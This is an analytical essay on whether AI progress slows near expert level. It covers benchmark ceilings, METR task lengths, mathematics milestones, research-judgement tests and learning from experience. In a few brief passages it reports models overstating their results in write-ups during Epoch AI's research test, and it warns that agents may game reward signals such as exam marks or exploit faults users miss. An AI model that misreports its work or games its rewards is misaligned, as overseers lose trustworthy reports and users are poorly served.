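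Even with good tasks and perfect checking, extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Over the range Shen and colleagues studied, each tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning added about the same number of points. Steady progress therefore depends on exponential growth in computing power, as it does in chess and Go.

### Which work can a computer check?

The cost of a check differs enormously between kinds of work. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

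| Work | What settles whether it succeeded | Time for one check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Under a second | Positions that never come up in self-play |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Seconds | Whether the theorem was worth proving |
| Competition mathematics | A known answer | Under a second | Bad reasoning that reaches the right number |
| Programming to a specification | Tests | Seconds to hours | Poor design, and inputs that nobody tested |
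| AI research | A training run and its scores | Hours to weeks | Whether the result holds at larger scale |
| Laboratory science | An experiment | Days to months | Causes that the experiment did not control for |
| Writing, design, legal advice | Expert opinion | Minutes to hours of an expert's time | Faults that experts share or overlook |
| Long-term strategy | What happens | Years | What would have happened otherwise |

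For tasks near the top of the table, developers can turn computing power directly into improvement, so running out of human examples should matter little. In the last row, checking a plan is about as hard as making one. A company that enters a new market and fails after five years gets only one result, which may have been due to luck, and it can't go back and try the alternative.

Most jobs combine tasks from several rows. Tests can check a software engineer's code, but it may take a year to learn whether they chose the right thing to build. In AI research, a model can quickly check whether a change speeds up a small training run, but it takes much longer to find out whether an unfashionable line of work will pay off. AI systems could therefore write flawless experiments but choose which ones to run no better than the best people do.

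Skills learned on tasks that are easy to check might carry over to the rest, since careful reasoning learned on proofs should help somewhat with planning. If they carried over well, developers could train models on mathematics and code and get strategic skill with little extra training. In the Forethought essay, Davidson says that what models learn from reinforcement learning still transfers only to a fairly limited extent, and that automating AI research may therefore require separate training data for most parts of the work.

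## Has progress slowed where AI has reached expert level?

The catch-up argument predicts that progress in a skill will slow once models are about as good as the best people at it. The slowdown should be sharpest where a computer can't check the work, because developers have little there to replace human examples with. Both predictions could be tested by late 2026, because models had reached expert level in much of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and researchers had also evaluated them on work that only people can judge.

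### When a flattening score means nothing

Many test scores flatten near expert level, often because there are few points left to gain. In the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, a model's score on a test follows an S-curve that depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. Suppose ability rises by one unit every year, and human experts score 73% on a certain test. The last column shows what happens if one in ten answers in the key is wrong.

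| Year | Score with a perfect key | Gain over the year before | Score with a faulty key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | | 11% |
| 2 | 27% | 15 | 24% |
| 3 | 50% | 23 | 45% |
| 4 (expert level) | 73% | 23 | 66% |
| 5 | 88% | 15 | 79% |
| 6 | 95% | 7 | 86% |
| 7 | 98% | 3 | 88% |

The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 3 within three years of reaching expert level, although the model improves at the same rate throughout. With the faulty answer key, the score levels off near 90%, and a reader might conclude that the last tenth of the questions was too hard for machines.

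Both problems are common. Ho and colleagues note that most AI tests saturate within years or even months of their release, and that errors in a test can keep scores below 100%. Epoch AI reviewed a batch of tests in October 2026 and had enough information to grade four. It rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

A measure can also hide a real slowdown. People write new tests to tell current models apart, so a test from 2025 focuses on what models were just learning to do that year. If new tests favour the skills that developers train hardest, combined scores will rise faster than overall ability.

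### Two measures that don't run out at 100%

Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests, so harder tests can still measure progress when easier ones saturate. Only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, while models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in another issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026. The index rose by about 17 points in the 14 months between the first two models and by 20 in the 12 months between the last two. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score, which lies above the trend, is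 one data point.

METR's measure, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, has grown even more dramatically.

| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Longest in METR's older set of tasks | April 2026 | About 17 hours |
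| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | November 2026 | About a working week |

The bottom row comes from a new set of tasks that METR introduced on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023. The doubling time has therefore shortened, although the catch-up argument implies it should lengthen.

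The growth also surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest task length would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

None of these lengths is precise. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, figures above 16 hours were unreliable on the older tasks because too few of those tasks were still hard. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the lengths and their doubling time, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error in those times could more than double or halve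 the lengths, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The recalculation did not test whether METR hired stronger people to time the harder tasks, which would distort the trend itself.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) is a different reanalysis, covering 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by the time of GPT-5, so each doubling of the time horizon since then has represented more progress than some earlier ones did.

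The index rises in a straight line and task length rises exponentially, but the two are nearly the same curve on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that each unit of ability on the index's original scale multiplies task length by about 40, so steady gains on the index correspond to steady doublings in length. Neither shape is the true shape of progress. The catch-up argument depends on whether the pace on a given scale falls, and so far it has risen on both.

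Neither measure includes a threshold for expert level, however. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, so even a week-long task may be work that programmers have demonstrated many times. The results are some evidence against the worry that trial and error teaches too little per attempt on long projects, since progress hasn't visibly slowed as models have gone from two-hour tasks to week-long ones. But they can't show what happens once models surpass the best humans.

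### The S-curve that bent in June 2025

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's own data already showed a bend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that had set records on METR's scale and fitted

task length = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so γ (gamma) is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at its turning point, where it has reached half the ceiling. The fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025. It also came much closer to the data than METR's exponential did, typically missing by about 5 minutes instead of 18.

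Ge and colleagues don't state the curve's ceiling, but their result puts an upper limit on it. The curve passed close to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so it must have been below that in June. It can never go much above twice GPT-5's figure, or about four and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded the ceiling. METR published its result on 19 December 2025, almost seven weeks before the paper's date, but the newest model in the paper was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November. One noisy measurement would not have settled the matter, but Opus 4.6 followed in February, and even the bottom of its wide range, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, which is about a ninth of a working week.

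The curve fitted so well and failed so quickly partly because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising the error measured in minutes. A ten-minute error then counts the same for a model that can do ten-second tasks as for one that can do two-hour tasks, so the last few models determine nearly the whole curve. METR fits the logarithm of task length, which gives every doubling equal weight. METR also objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

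The paper's other model, which is more interesting for the catch-up argument, multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. It places the base model's turning point in November 2024 and reasoning's in June 2026. In this model, progress from larger models and more data was already fading when reinforcement learning on reasoning took over, which resembles imitation running out and something else replacing it. However, nearly all the record-setting models after September 2024 were reasoning models, so there is little data on how base models would have done on their own. The split between base-model and reasoning gains also depends on the assumed shapes of the curves.

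This model predicted about the same growth as METR's trend until early July 2026, and a plateau afterwards. METR's November results show no plateau, although the change of tasks makes the comparison less exact. Ge and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, writing that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep growth going and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

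A theorem in the paper shows that when several S-curves with turning points evenly spaced in time are multiplied together, the growth rate of the product falls a step each time one of them levels off. With three S-curves, the growth rate goes roughly from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, so the doubling time increases by half, then doubles, and then growth stops. In METR's recent data, the doubling time has shortened instead. For a product of S-curves, this can happen only if a new curve is added or an existing one gets steeper. In the toy model of AI progress, that means f, the rate of improvement without copying, is rising.

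### Mathematics from the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the best field in which to look for a slowdown beyond human level, because human achievement in it can be ranked by level and a proof checker can verify whether a proof is correct. The dates below are close enough together to show the pace of progress.

| Date | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry program score 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Silver medal among the world's best school students |
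| July 2025 | Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each score 35 of 42 | Gold medal |
| December 2025 | Two systems solve all 12 problems from that month's Putnam competition | A perfect score is very rare among the undergraduates who enter |
| September 2026 | Anthropic publishes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | People proved the theorem in the 1990s but had not finished a computer-checked version |
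| November 2026 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Open since 1859 |

AI took a year to go from a silver medal to a gold, and 16 months to go from a gold medal to a proof that had eluded mathematicians for 167 years. By human standards, the second step is far longer. A gold medallist needs perhaps ten more years of training to become a good research mathematician, and almost none ever solve a problem that famous. If progress had slowed sharply at the level of human experts, the second step should have taken many years.

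The two results from late 2026 differ in kind. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved this, so the task was to write out every step, including the large body of mathematics he relied on, in a form that a computer could verify. That is closer to copying than to discovery, but it is still impressive as a long project. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote the verifiable proof in 11 days under one researcher.

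The Riemann hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and those points determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Because there was no proof to copy, this is frontier expansion in the terms of the catch-up argument, and the clearest case of it outside games.

Still, one famous theorem doesn't show how fast progress is. Companies put great effort into well-known problems and announce their successes, and the table leaves out how much computation each result took. Each of AlphaProof's later gains on olympiad problems took far more computation than the one before. If the computation needed for each further gain rose as steeply between 2024 and 2026, progress for a fixed amount of computation may have slowed a great deal, even though progress over time did not appear to slow. People also still choose most of the problems.

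Competition scores flattened as expected. GPT-5.5 scored 98.3% on the 2026 AIME, which leaves later models less than two percentage points to gain. Someone who followed only that test would have concluded that AI stopped improving at mathematics in the year of the Riemann proof.

Theoretical physics offers a similar picture on shorter problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations with definite answers, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions, so the original answer key would have made the model look worse than the experts on problems where it had done better.

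A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%, so the test can no longer separate GPT-6 Astra from a much stronger model. It does show that a model can match specialists on day-long calculations that it can't have read. Testing whether models have gone beyond specialists in physics would require problems that specialists can't solve.

### Research that nobody can mark automatically

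Results look very different once the work includes deciding what to do.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a method for training AI and compared their best ideas with a recent human method that the models had never seen. Each model had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method from their training. This fits the catch-up argument, which predicts that models do better when they have something to copy, although the newer models were also stronger in general.

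The human method is a demanding standard because researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work, while the failures go unrecorded. Most human experts given the same budget and the same few attempts would also fail to match it. The result therefore shows that the models are below the best output of a whole field, but not that they are below a typical researcher.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) avoided that difficulty by asking people to judge the work. AI agents worked on two research questions whose human answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but this split between the engineering and the final results is what we would expect if models have learned the parts of research that a computer can check.

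*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests judgement on its own. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picked the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, and the researchers estimate that a human would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on average, and would do at least as well as the best model about one time in 25. Testing several models makes it more likely that one would reach 60% by luck, so the score is weak evidence that any of them could judge the proposals. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

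The flat TASTE result is valuable because few tests of judgement have been run on successive generations of models. But the test also has a ceiling: if people agree with the experts only 77% of the time, a model with better judgement than the experts would also disagree with them often and lose marks for it.

METR's November tasks gave similar results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and concluded in October that they could not yet do the jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real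 work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round that included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index, neither of which met the standard expected of an employee.

These results show that models are below expert level at judgement, so they can't show whether progress slows at that level. They do support the claim that copying people gets AI less far in work that leaves few records of how people did it.

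### Is messy work falling further behind?

In November 2025, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* that no slowdown had yet appeared. He also expected a "messiness tax", with models doing worse on real work than on tidy tests. He thought this tax might be a constant fraction, in which case the length of real tasks that models can complete would double as fast as the length of test tasks.

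For checkable work, results over the year since then have supported his view. Task length has grown from about two hours to about a week, and the index has risen slightly faster than before.

It is more doubtful that the tax is constant. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33 and task lengths doubled every 3.6 months, AI's performance in real work would trail its test results by a constant 18 months or so. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

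Part of that gap could come from flaws in the comparison. Naam's benchmark figures are estimates converted from Epoch AI's index, and staff may give a model harder jobs as it improves, which would hold down its measured success. The data also cover only four months. Still, the workplace figures come from the companies with the most experience of using AI at work, and they are the closest thing to a direct test of whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to real work. METR had earlier found a related effect, with models doing substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

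### What else could explain the pattern

The inputs to AI grew throughout, so a steady trend can conceal a falling return. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running models grew even faster. But additions of computing capacity had been growing about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI's index sped up while that growth slowed, so more computing can't fully explain the acceleration. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

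Help from AI itself is harder to rule out. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI had about doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR removed much of the supporting detail from the public version and, according to an online explainer by Globaia, concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If the estimate is right and had applied to the whole industry all year, which is surely too generous, the index would have gained about 10 points without AI's help instead of 20, less than the longer trend of 14 points a year. That would match the case in the toy model where a rising f exactly hides the end of copying, but the data can't distinguish that case from one with no slowdown.

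The main rival explanation for slow progress in judgement is that developers have neglected it. They have spent their money on skills that can be checked automatically, where reinforcement learning works best, and nobody has reported a comparable effort to train research taste. Models might improve quickly at it if someone tried. Games give this view a little support. Epoch AI found that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a card game that rewards planning many turns ahead under uncertainty, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Models can evidently choose well over a long sequence of moves when every run ends in a clear win or loss.

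Research taste has no such clear result to train on. When experts judge proposals instead, they agree with one another only about three-quarters of the time, and a model trained on their choices would learn to imitate them. To train a model with better judgement than the experts, a developer would need to know which proposals succeeded.

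## Would learning from experience remove the slowdown?

The surest way to find out which research proposals succeed is to carry them out. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, think AI systems should learn most things this way. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents, which are AI systems that act, observe what happens and act again, will come to improve mainly through their own experience. They expect this experience to eventually far exceed the amount of human data used in today's systems. If they are right, AI systems will not run out of things to learn near the level of the best humans.

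### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the data that could improve a strong system. They also say that progress from imitation alone is slowing, but give no figures. Epoch AI's index fits this claim, since models without reasoning training have lately improved less than half as fast as the best models. However, developers may have stopped putting their best work into models without reasoning training, which could explain part of the gap.

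Even unlimited human data would leave out what people have not yet discovered. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by the actions of spirits. The same agent trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to mechanics by making predictions, running experiments and changing their theories when the results disagreed. An agent that only copies today's experts will inherit any mistake they all share, just as a majority vote does.

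Silver and Sutton therefore want data that improve as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from human proofs and then generated about 100 million of its own. A fixed method of producing synthetic data would soon yield data too easy for an improving system. An agent's own attempts continue to provide useful data because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never does.

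The agent also needs a reward that doesn't depend on what experts already believe. Developers often ask a person to judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that the judge fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the results of an action. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam marks. People's opinions can also count if they come after the action. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it.

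Measured results can mislead as well. A tutor rewarded for exam marks may teach exam technique instead of Spanish. Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that chooses and combines the signals to suit the user's goal. This network would change when the user reports dissatisfaction. A little human judgement would then steer a lot of learning, although the agent could still exploit any fault the user doesn't notice.

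Their last requirement is that a system learn over a long period. Systems that answer a question and start afresh with the next one can't learn from the effects of an answer a month later. An agent that followed one person's health for years could try something with a short-term drawback and find out whether it helped in the long run.

### What the curve would look like

The toy model of AI progress, in which the yearly gain was a copying term plus the frontier rate f, can illustrate the effect of learning from experience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three systems start at zero and human level is 100. The first only copies, closing half the remaining gap each year. The second learns only from experience and gains 8 points a year. The third does both.

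| Ability after | Imitation only | Experience only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 3 years | 88 | 24 | 102 |
| 5 years | 97 | 40 | 118 |
| 10 years | 100 | 80 | 158 |
| 15 years | 100 | 120 | 198 |

The system that learns only from experience trails the imitator for twelve years and then overtakes it. Its progress doesn't slow at human level (100 points) because it never learned by copying people, but it never has a fast period either. The system that learns from both imitation and experience is ahead throughout, though its progress slows from 58 points in the first year to 8 points a year from the fourth.

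So learning from experience removes the ceiling for every system that uses it, but it removes the slowdown only for a system that forgoes the fast start human data provides. Today's leading models began with human text, so they belong in the right-hand column. Their progress will slow near human level unless f grows, as it would if experience became easier to gather or the learning methods improved.

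The table assumes that human data have no effect on f. The evidence on this is mixed. DeepMind's Go program did better without human games, but its StarCraft program needed them.

### Why games were easier

AlphaGo Zero made up for its slow start within a day because a computer can play a game of Go at almost no cost, the rules are exact and the result is known immediately. Reinforcement learning also mastered backgammon, poker and many video games, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these methods "did not leap the gap" to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards seem ill-defined. They think developers can now cross that gap because language models have shown that one system can attempt a wide variety of tasks, and newer agents can use computers as people do.

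Feedback from real work is slow to collect partly because it is noisy. Suppose a sales agent is testing whether a new pitch wins 11% of customers where the old one wins 10%. A standard statistical test needs about 15,000 customers for each pitch to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A company that sees 100 customers a week would need nearly six years to test both. Stockfish's developers also need many trials to detect small improvements, but they can run more games.

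A model with millions of users could run the sales test in a day, so wide deployment can provide a large enough sample. Some results still take time to appear, however large the sample. Learning a treatment's effect on five-year survival takes at least five years unless some earlier sign predicts it reliably. Results are also ambiguous when something else, such as a competitor's price, changed at the same time.

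Self-play also keeps the two sides evenly matched, so each result gives close to the maximum of one bit of information. Most real-world tasks don't get harder as an agent gets better, so a sales agent that closes nearly every sale, or a driver who hardly ever makes a mistake, learns very little from another ordinary day.

### Learning to drive

Driving shows how much experience machines can need to learn something people learn quickly. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026). Self-driving companies have used billions of miles of data. The apparent size of the gap depends on what counts as the teenager's practice. The table assumes 3 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, or 100 million hours.

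| What counts as the teenager's practice | Teenager's hours | Machine's hours for each of the teenager's |
|---|---|---|
| Driving practice only | 20 | 5 million |
| Every waking hour up to the age of 16 | About 93,000 | About 1,100 |

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the lower row on the grounds that people start driving lessons after nearly two decades of learning about objects, motion and other people's intentions. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and co-authors hid the cues that players of a simple video game rely on, such as recognisable ladders and monsters. When the main object cues were masked together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, so much of what looks like fast learning was knowledge the players already had.

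Patel's figure already allows for the teenager's earlier life, and he still puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He rejects the idea that evolution did the rest of the training, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store what a leading model holds in terabytes of weights. He also doesn't attribute children's faster learning to the amount of sensory data they take in, since blind and deaf people reach the same general intelligence with much less.

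A bigger model wouldn't close the gap either, on the usual formula for how language models improve:

loss = L + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

where loss measures prediction errors, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and L, A and B are constants. When a developer spends computing power in the cheapest way, the model-size term is about 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. That would cut the data needed by 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5 times, which agrees with Patel's figure of roughly 10. He puts people's advantage at thousands to millions.

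Steven Byrnes, who expects a more brain-like kind of AI, made a sharper version of the point in reply to the LessWrong post. He argued that nobody can train a general learning program on 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, add 30 hours in a real car, and get a competent driver. If that were possible, someone would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The post's author agreed that some ideas are missing, but gave about a 60% chance that a scaled-up version of an existing method could drive as well as a person after roughly two years of varied real driving. The scaled-up system would need more than 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla.

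That method, EfficientZero, learns to predict what the environment will do and then practises inside its own predictions. Byrnes objects that this simulated practice still counts as practice, so it doesn't make the program as quick a learner as a person. He is right about the comparison with brains, but the scarce resource that matters for the slowdown is real-world experience, and a method that replaces most of it with computing power would help a great deal. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 900 times a teenager's practice but thousands of times less than the 100 million hours in the table.

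A self-driving car needs much more data to surpass human drivers than to match them. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles. A car exactly as safe would have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one, so it takes about that many miles without a fatal crash to be confident that the car is safer. Engineers can learn from near misses and minor collisions long before that, but those also get rarer as the car improves. In driving, the data from experience become less useful as the agent gets better, which is the opposite of what Silver and Sutton expect.

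### Can practice inside a data centre do the work?

Tom Davidson thinks such costs will matter much less once AI systems do AI research. His argument in the Forethought essay depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the method behind AlphaZero can train networks to play either game. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first used to process text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, but people can also learn string theory.

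He expects automated researchers to use this fact to look for a method that learns from as little data as people do. They would develop it on digital tasks such as mathematics and programming, then test it on digital tasks as different as World of Warcraft, accounting software and awkward government computer systems, and on a few real jobs. A method that handled all of those would probably handle the rest of the economy. The AI would still need real data about each job, but only about as much as a person needs, and it could supplement that data with simulated practice.

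Davidson considers companies' secrecy a more serious obstacle than the shortage of data. Many firms have refused to let AI developers train on their records, since competitors might use a model that had learned their methods. He expects developers either to pay firms enough to change their minds or to build a separate model for each one. Separate models would slow learning because nobody could pool the results. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from November, he still held that neither data nor the difference between the laboratory and the real world would stop an intelligence explosion.

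Tom Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but not that this would quickly produce skill at everything else. Better learning methods still need data to learn from, and he thinks the relevant data do not exist for most tasks. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He compares an AI perfected in a data centre to himself preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within five minutes.

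Reed distrusts simulated practice for two reasons. First, an AI in a data centre can't tell whether its simulation is accurate in a field it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Customers' reactions to a new product depend on preferences they may never have put into words, so a simulated market would only reproduce its designer's guesses.

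His second reason is strong for markets, elections and negotiations, but weak for materials or engines, which follow physical laws that a simulator can approximate. It applies to people too, since a human entrepreneur can't simulate the market either and learns by trying things. If AI learned as much from each trial as a person does, it could at least match the entrepreneur, and thousands of copies could share what they learned. So Davidson's case is convincing for reaching human level in most jobs. Getting far beyond that level would require observing outcomes that nobody has seen yet, and the delays Reed describes would be hard to avoid.

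Reed doubts that researchers could develop the better learning method inside a data centre, because they can't judge such a method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Davidson would give them some real tasks, so this part of the dispute is about how many are enough, which nobody has measured.

Sutton objects to simulation for a different reason. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, an agent's knowledge is a rough approximation that fits some circumstances and not others, so the agent has to keep adjusting as circumstances change. An agent that finished learning before release would soon be out of date, even if its simulator had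 been excellent.

Sutton's hypothesis is hard to dispute as a description, but it doesn't show that simulated practice is a mistake. Airline pilots benefit from training in simulators that leave out most of the world. A flawed simulator is a problem mainly if the agent can never correct what it learned there. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself recommends that agents build a model of the world, use it to plan, and correct it based on what happens next.

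Some people who stress real-world data are optimistic about existing methods. *A Stargate for Data* (willdepue, July 2026) claims that pre-training and reinforcement learning will be enough for most economically valuable work if someone collects data in every field on an enormous scale. Patel took a similar view of common office tasks in June. A company can train a model very wastefully and still profit, because it can sell the resulting skill billions of times. That reasoning works less well above human level, where nobody has the skill yet, so the company can't buy examples of it.

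By November Patel had moved towards Davidson's conclusion. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because of AI's progress on work that a computer can check. If automated researchers can find a way for AI to learn from little data, his earlier figures about driving describe a limit of current methods, not a permanent one.

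### Two companies testing the idea

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company since writing the essay, and the two companies differ on simulation. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, plans to build a "superlearner" with no pre-training and no imitation, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by its investor Sequoia Capital. The superlearner is meant to discover everything from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs by acting "in a world built to teach it". This approach belongs in the middle column of the table. A built world is a simulator, so the project depends on whether what the agent learns there carries over to reality.

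Investors have put a lot of money into learning from experience. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first investment round in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is also backing the company. NVIDIA is working with it on computing systems for reinforcement learning, and Google Cloud will supply the machines (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Three of the six cofounders who joined in September had worked on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that needed human games. These announcements are about money, chips and staff, and give little basis for judging whether the approach works.

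Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026. They aim to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans continuously on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. One data-centre chip draws several hundred watts. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. He objects that systems that only generate text or images can't evaluate what they produce, so they can vary an idea but can't select the good variations.

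The research plan goes back to Sutton's 2025 talk at the NeurIPS conference, *The Oak Architecture*. In this design, every part of the agent keeps learning, and the agent builds its own higher-level concepts. It notices a useful feature of its surroundings, sets itself the task of reaching it, learns how, learns to predict the result, and uses that prediction in planning. A baby might notice that a door can be open, practise opening it, and later plan a route through it.

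Another part of the plan gives every weight its own learning speed. Ordinary training uses broadly similar settings for the whole network, so a speed that suits new facts may overwrite old ones. Sutton published a method for simple predictors in 1992, which *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets out and builds on. After each prediction, the method adjusts a weight's step size, the amount by which one error changes that weight:

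change in log(step size) = θ × (error × input) × h

Here θ (theta) is a small constant and h is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. If the newest correction points the same way as the recent ones, the weight has been moving too slowly and its step size grows. If corrections keep reversing, the weight is following noise and its step size shrinks. With θ = 0.01, a correction of 2 and h = 0.5, the step size grows by 1%. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Oak Lab has extended the method to whole networks as NetworkIDBD, which learns from one moment at a time without storing or replaying data.

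### Learning after release

The weights of most language models stop changing when their developers release them. The models can still use what is in the current conversation, and software can save notes for the next one. Silver and Sutton count this kind of adaptation as learning from experience, so learning from experience doesn't require weights that change every second. Davidson expects learning within the context to improve enormously, because it already needs far fewer examples than training does. He thinks it would probably have to store something richer than words.

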